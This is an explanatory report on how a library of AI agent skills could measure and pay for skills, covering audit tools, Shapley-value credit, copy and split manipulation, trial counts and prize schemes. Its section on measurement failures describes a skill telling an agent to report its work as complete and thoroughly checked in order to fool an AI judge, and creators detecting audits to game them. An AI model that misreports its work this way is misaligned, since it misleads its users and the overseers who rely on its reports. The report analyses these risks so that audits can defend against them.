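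Tests that record only success or failure miss effects too small to change the outcome. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) compared 1,946 pairs of runs, one with a skill and one without, and in 879 pairs both runs failed. Detailed checklists showed substantial improvements and losses within those 879 pairs. A payment based only on successes would count them all as zero.

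### Evidence from tests and from ordinary work

SkillAudit, which *From Fixed-Suite Benchmarking to Skill-Centered Assessment* (2026) describes, can test almost any skill because it writes new tasks for each one:

1. A language model reads the skill and writes three tasks that suit it.
2. An agent does each task once with the skill and once without.
3. Another model scores both results against the same checklist.
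4. The system compares the time and tokens that the two runs used.
5. It scans the skill for 21 kinds of security risk, then tests whether an agent would trigger the ones it finds.

If the agent passes nine of ten checklist items with the skill and seven without, the gain is 20 percentage points. Across 226 popular skills, GPT-5.4 with Codex passed 94.6% of items with the skill and 76.3% without, a gain of 18.3 points. But the runs with skills took 13% longer on average and used 24% more tokens, and payments based only on success would not reflect this.

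The safety score starts at 100, and each serious risk lowers it by up to 15 points, depending on the system's confidence that the risk exists and that an agent would trigger it. SkillAudit labels skills below 80 as risky, which applied to 17 of the 226. A skill whose only flaw was one proven way to steal passwords would score 85 and avoid the label. Usefulness and safety were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.11), so paying for usefulness would do little to reward safety. A library should refuse to pay for a skill with a serious flaw, however useful it is.

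These gains may also be too high, because SkillAudit designs its tasks around what the skill offers and the agent lacks. With only one run per condition, the scores for individual skills are too noisy to base pay on.

*SkillsVote* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gathers evidence from ordinary work instead. It divides the record of a finished job into subtasks, each with one goal and at most one skill. For each subtask, it records whether there is reliable evidence of success and whether the result came from the skill, the agent's own exploration or the surroundings. It also records which parts of the skill the agent used and anything new the agent learned. Only successful subtasks with a reusable discovery can lead to changes in the library.

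Starting from an empty library, this method raised the scores of three OpenAI models by 0.9 to 2.6 points on one programming benchmark and by 1.2 to 2.7 on another. A ready-made library of 10,000 selected open-source skills did less well, lowering GPT-5.5's scores on the two benchmarks by 1.7 and 2.3 points, though it helped a smaller model on both.

A library could use such records to pay only for skills that an agent followed. But an agent may follow a skill closely on a task it would have completed anyway, and the records can't show when this happens. In 60% of tasks in SkillAudit's tests with GPT-5.4, the agent passed more than 80% of the checklist without the skill. Li's survey also cites a benchmark in which heavily used skills were not always useful.

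### Dividing credit among several skills

If a task uses several skills, their contributions can overlap or depend on one another. The Shapley value handles this by adding the skills one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging how much the result improves when each skill joins:

φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)].

Here n is the number of skills, S runs over every group of skills that leaves out skill i, |S| is the size of the group, and v is the success rate with that group.

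Suppose an agent succeeds at a report 40% of the time without skills, 50% with a data-cleaning skill, 60% with a chart skill and 90% with both.

| Order | Cleaning adds | Charts add |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaning first | 10 points | 40 points |
| Charts first | 30 points | 20 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 20 points | 30 points |

The two values add up to the full gain of 50 points. A simpler rule, leave-one-out, removes each skill in turn and pays its creator for the points lost. It would credit cleaning with 30 points and charts with 40, so the library would pay for 70 points of improvement when it got only 50.

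Computing the Shapley value takes many agent runs because the number of possible groups doubles with each extra skill. Ten skills form 1,024 groups, and an agent must attempt many tasks with each one. Adding the skills in a random sample of orders takes fewer runs, but can still take many. *What Is a Skill Worth?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to the parts of a single skill. With 50 parts, 40 tasks and ten orders, its full procedure needs 40,800 agent runs. Using fewer tasks per order and stopping once the score matches that of the whole skill cuts this to about 1,860 runs, which would still cost $186 at ten cents each.

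The library must also decide what counts as a group's value. *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks* (2026), a proposal for paying publishers whose work appears in AI answers, shows that different definitions divide the payment differently. An equal split and a rule that rewards whoever first published the information are both Shapley values, but they come from different definitions of a group's value.

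### How copies and splits change the shares

Suppose Dana and Eli publish identical skills, and either one is enough to complete a task. Each skill has a Shapley value of half the total. If Dana publishes a second copy, she owns two of the three identical skills, so her share rises to two thirds. *A Marketplace for Data* (2018) uses this example to show that the Shapley value is a poor fit for goods that people can copy for free.

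*Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) proves that the problem arises whenever each addition helps less as the group grows. It compares the Shapley value with the Banzhaf value, which averages a member's contribution over all possible groups of the other members, weighting each group equally. The table also includes a penalty from *A Marketplace for Data* that reduces pay for similar items.

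| Rule | Dana before copying | Dana after | Eli before | Eli after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 50% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| Banzhaf value | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Shapley value with similarity penalty | 18% | 9% | 18% | 5% |
| Leave-one-out | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last three rules stop Dana from gaining by publishing a copy, but two of them still let her hurt Eli that way. Leave-one-out pays neither of them from the start, because removing one skill makes no difference while the other remains. The similarity penalty leaves most of the money undistributed. *A Marketplace for Data* proves that if sellers are anonymous, no rule can both pay out the full value and prevent gains from copying.

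Creators can gain by splitting a skill as well as by copying it. If a task needs both Dana's and Eli's skills, each has a Shapley value of one half. If Dana divides hers into two necessary parts, she gets two thirds, and with five parts she gets five sixths. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, use the two-part case to prove that no rule can always pay each account its exact Shapley value and also prevent creators from gaining by opening extra accounts.

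Their remedy is to group near-copies and treat each group as one contributor. In tests on artificial data, a cheat who made copies earned 1.74 times the honest income under the ordinary Shapley value, but 0.96 times with grouping. Grouping by similarity doesn't catch a skill that has been split up, because its parts do different things. To catch this, the library would need to know that the parts have the same owner. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) describes another defence, which always adds the original before the copy so that the copy gets no credit. This requires knowing who copied whom.

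### How the measurement can go wrong

Creators can tailor their skills to the test. SkillsBench guards against this by using skills that people wrote independently of its tasks and rejecting any that contain expected answers or exact solution commands. Once pay depends on the score, creators have a reason to get around such checks, as Goodhart's law predicts. Keeping the test tasks secret helps less when creators host their own skills, because they see every test request. They could recognise an audit and use a better model for it, or even do the work by hand.

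SkillAudit has no fixed set of tasks to leak, but it bases both the tasks and the checklist on the creator's text. A creator could make an unusual report format part of the skill. If the checklist then asked for that format, the agent would fail without the skill and pass with it, even if no caller wanted the format.

A skill could also tell the agent to describe its work as complete and thoroughly checked, which might raise the skill's score if an AI judge reads only the final report. A program that tests the output is harder to game, but it can't evaluate every kind of work. For work that can't be tested this way, the library can have people check a sample of the AI judge's scores.

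Callers may misreport results too. A caller who pays more for a success can save money by reporting it as a failure, and a creator's friend can report a failure as a success. Friends can also fail on purpose in runs without the skill, which makes the skill's contribution look larger. Burnat and Davidson cite work by Zheng and colleagues showing that exaggerated reports of value can raise payments under the Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out rules. The library should therefore choose which runs go without the skill and check the results itself.

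Even with honest measurement, a skill's contribution can disappear as models improve. In SkillAudit's tests with Codex, GPT-5.1 passed 63.0% of items without skills and gained 24.8 points from them, while GPT-5.4 passed 76.3% and gained 18.3. Skills added 65 points where GPT-5.4 alone passed less than half the checklist, but only three where it passed more than 80%. If a newer model does as well alone as the old one did with the skill, the creator's pay falls to zero even though the skill is as good as before.

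A stronger model can gain more from a skill than a weaker one, because the weaker model may be unable to follow it. In SkillsBench, GPT-5.5 with the OpenHands agent program gained 15.8 points from a starting rate of 51.5%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite gained 4.1 from a starting rate of 16.0%. A library could promise creators a fixed payment rate for six months between tests so that a new model doesn't suddenly end their income, but it would then overpay for some skills until the next test.

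### How many trials an audit needs

Chance makes small gains hard to measure. To compare two success rates, the number of runs needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 keeps the risk of finding a difference where none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Without the skill | With the skill | Runs in each condition |
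|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | About 39,200 |
| 50% | 55% | About 1,560 |
| 90% | 95% | About 430 |
| 50% | 60% | About 380 |
| 50% | 90% | About 17 |

Detecting a five-point gain from 50% takes about 3,120 runs, or $312 at ten cents each. The library can reduce this by giving the agent the same tasks with and without the skill, so that differences in difficulty cancel out. Suppose the agent succeeds only with the skill on 10% of tasks and only without it on 5%. The test then needs about 460 tasks, or 920 runs, and costs about $92. For a skill priced at one cent per call, that would be 10% of the revenue from 92,000 calls. At list price, the average agent service outside the top three would take about 40 years to earn $92.

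Testing many skills at once takes fewer runs than testing them one at a time, because each run provides evidence about every skill in the set. In *Not All Skills Help*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the agent a random selection of skills in each run, then compare the runs that included a given skill with those that didn't. They found that a rule for checking music playback distracted an agent from a shopping task.

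Wang and colleagues used 12 random selections on 15 tasks, or 180 runs per model. This was enough to improve the agent's choice of skills, but not to set pay. Even if results on the 15 tasks were independent, a skill's average effect could have a margin of error of about 15 points.

A library that hosts skills could also run the test on real calls by withholding a skill from a random 5% of them, with the callers' consent. In the worst case, it would need about 16,500 calls to detect a five-point gain, including about 825 without the skill. Creators couldn't prepare for the tasks, because they would be callers' ordinary work. However, some of the 825 calls without the skill would give callers a worse result.

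### Calls with audits, prizes and grants

Since the library can't afford to audit every skill, it could use calls to set provisional pay and correct it with random audits. In the first example, a per-call royalty overpays the common skill's creator by $65 and underpays the rare skill's creator by the same amount. If the library audits one skill in ten, each correction must be ten times as large for average pay to be correct. The rare skill's creator would have a one-in-ten chance of an extra $650. But the common skill's creator, if audited, would owe $650 after earning $100, and someone with a throwaway account would not pay it.

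The library can solve this by holding back part of each royalty and always auditing the highest earners. Suppose it holds back half for three months, and a useless skill earns $1,000. The creator keeps $950 on average if the chance of an audit is 10%, but only $500 if an audit is certain. The audit costs about $92. It only has to establish that the skill's gain is too small to justify the full rate, which doesn't require measuring a one-point gain exactly.

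A prize works better for a rarely used but valuable skill. The library names a task, sets a test and pays whoever does best. For the obscure tax form discussed earlier, a $600 prize would pay the creator as much as the royalties did. The skill could then be free to use, so no fee would deter callers and nobody would gain from fake calls. But the library has to know what to ask for, losing entrants work for nothing, and the winner has no reason to repair the skill later. Paying the prize in instalments, as long as the skill keeps passing new tests, would give the winner a reason to maintain it.

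Retrospective grants reward skills that have already proved useful, including ones that nobody thought to request. Judges can wait for audits, callers' experience and evidence of who wrote the original before deciding. They can also reward safety work that brings no extra calls. However, well-known creators may get noticed more easily, and all creators have to do the work first and guess what a committee will value. Similar uncertainty weakened IBM's awards for reused code. A library could reduce this uncertainty by announcing the total budget and the criteria in advance and making grants every few months.
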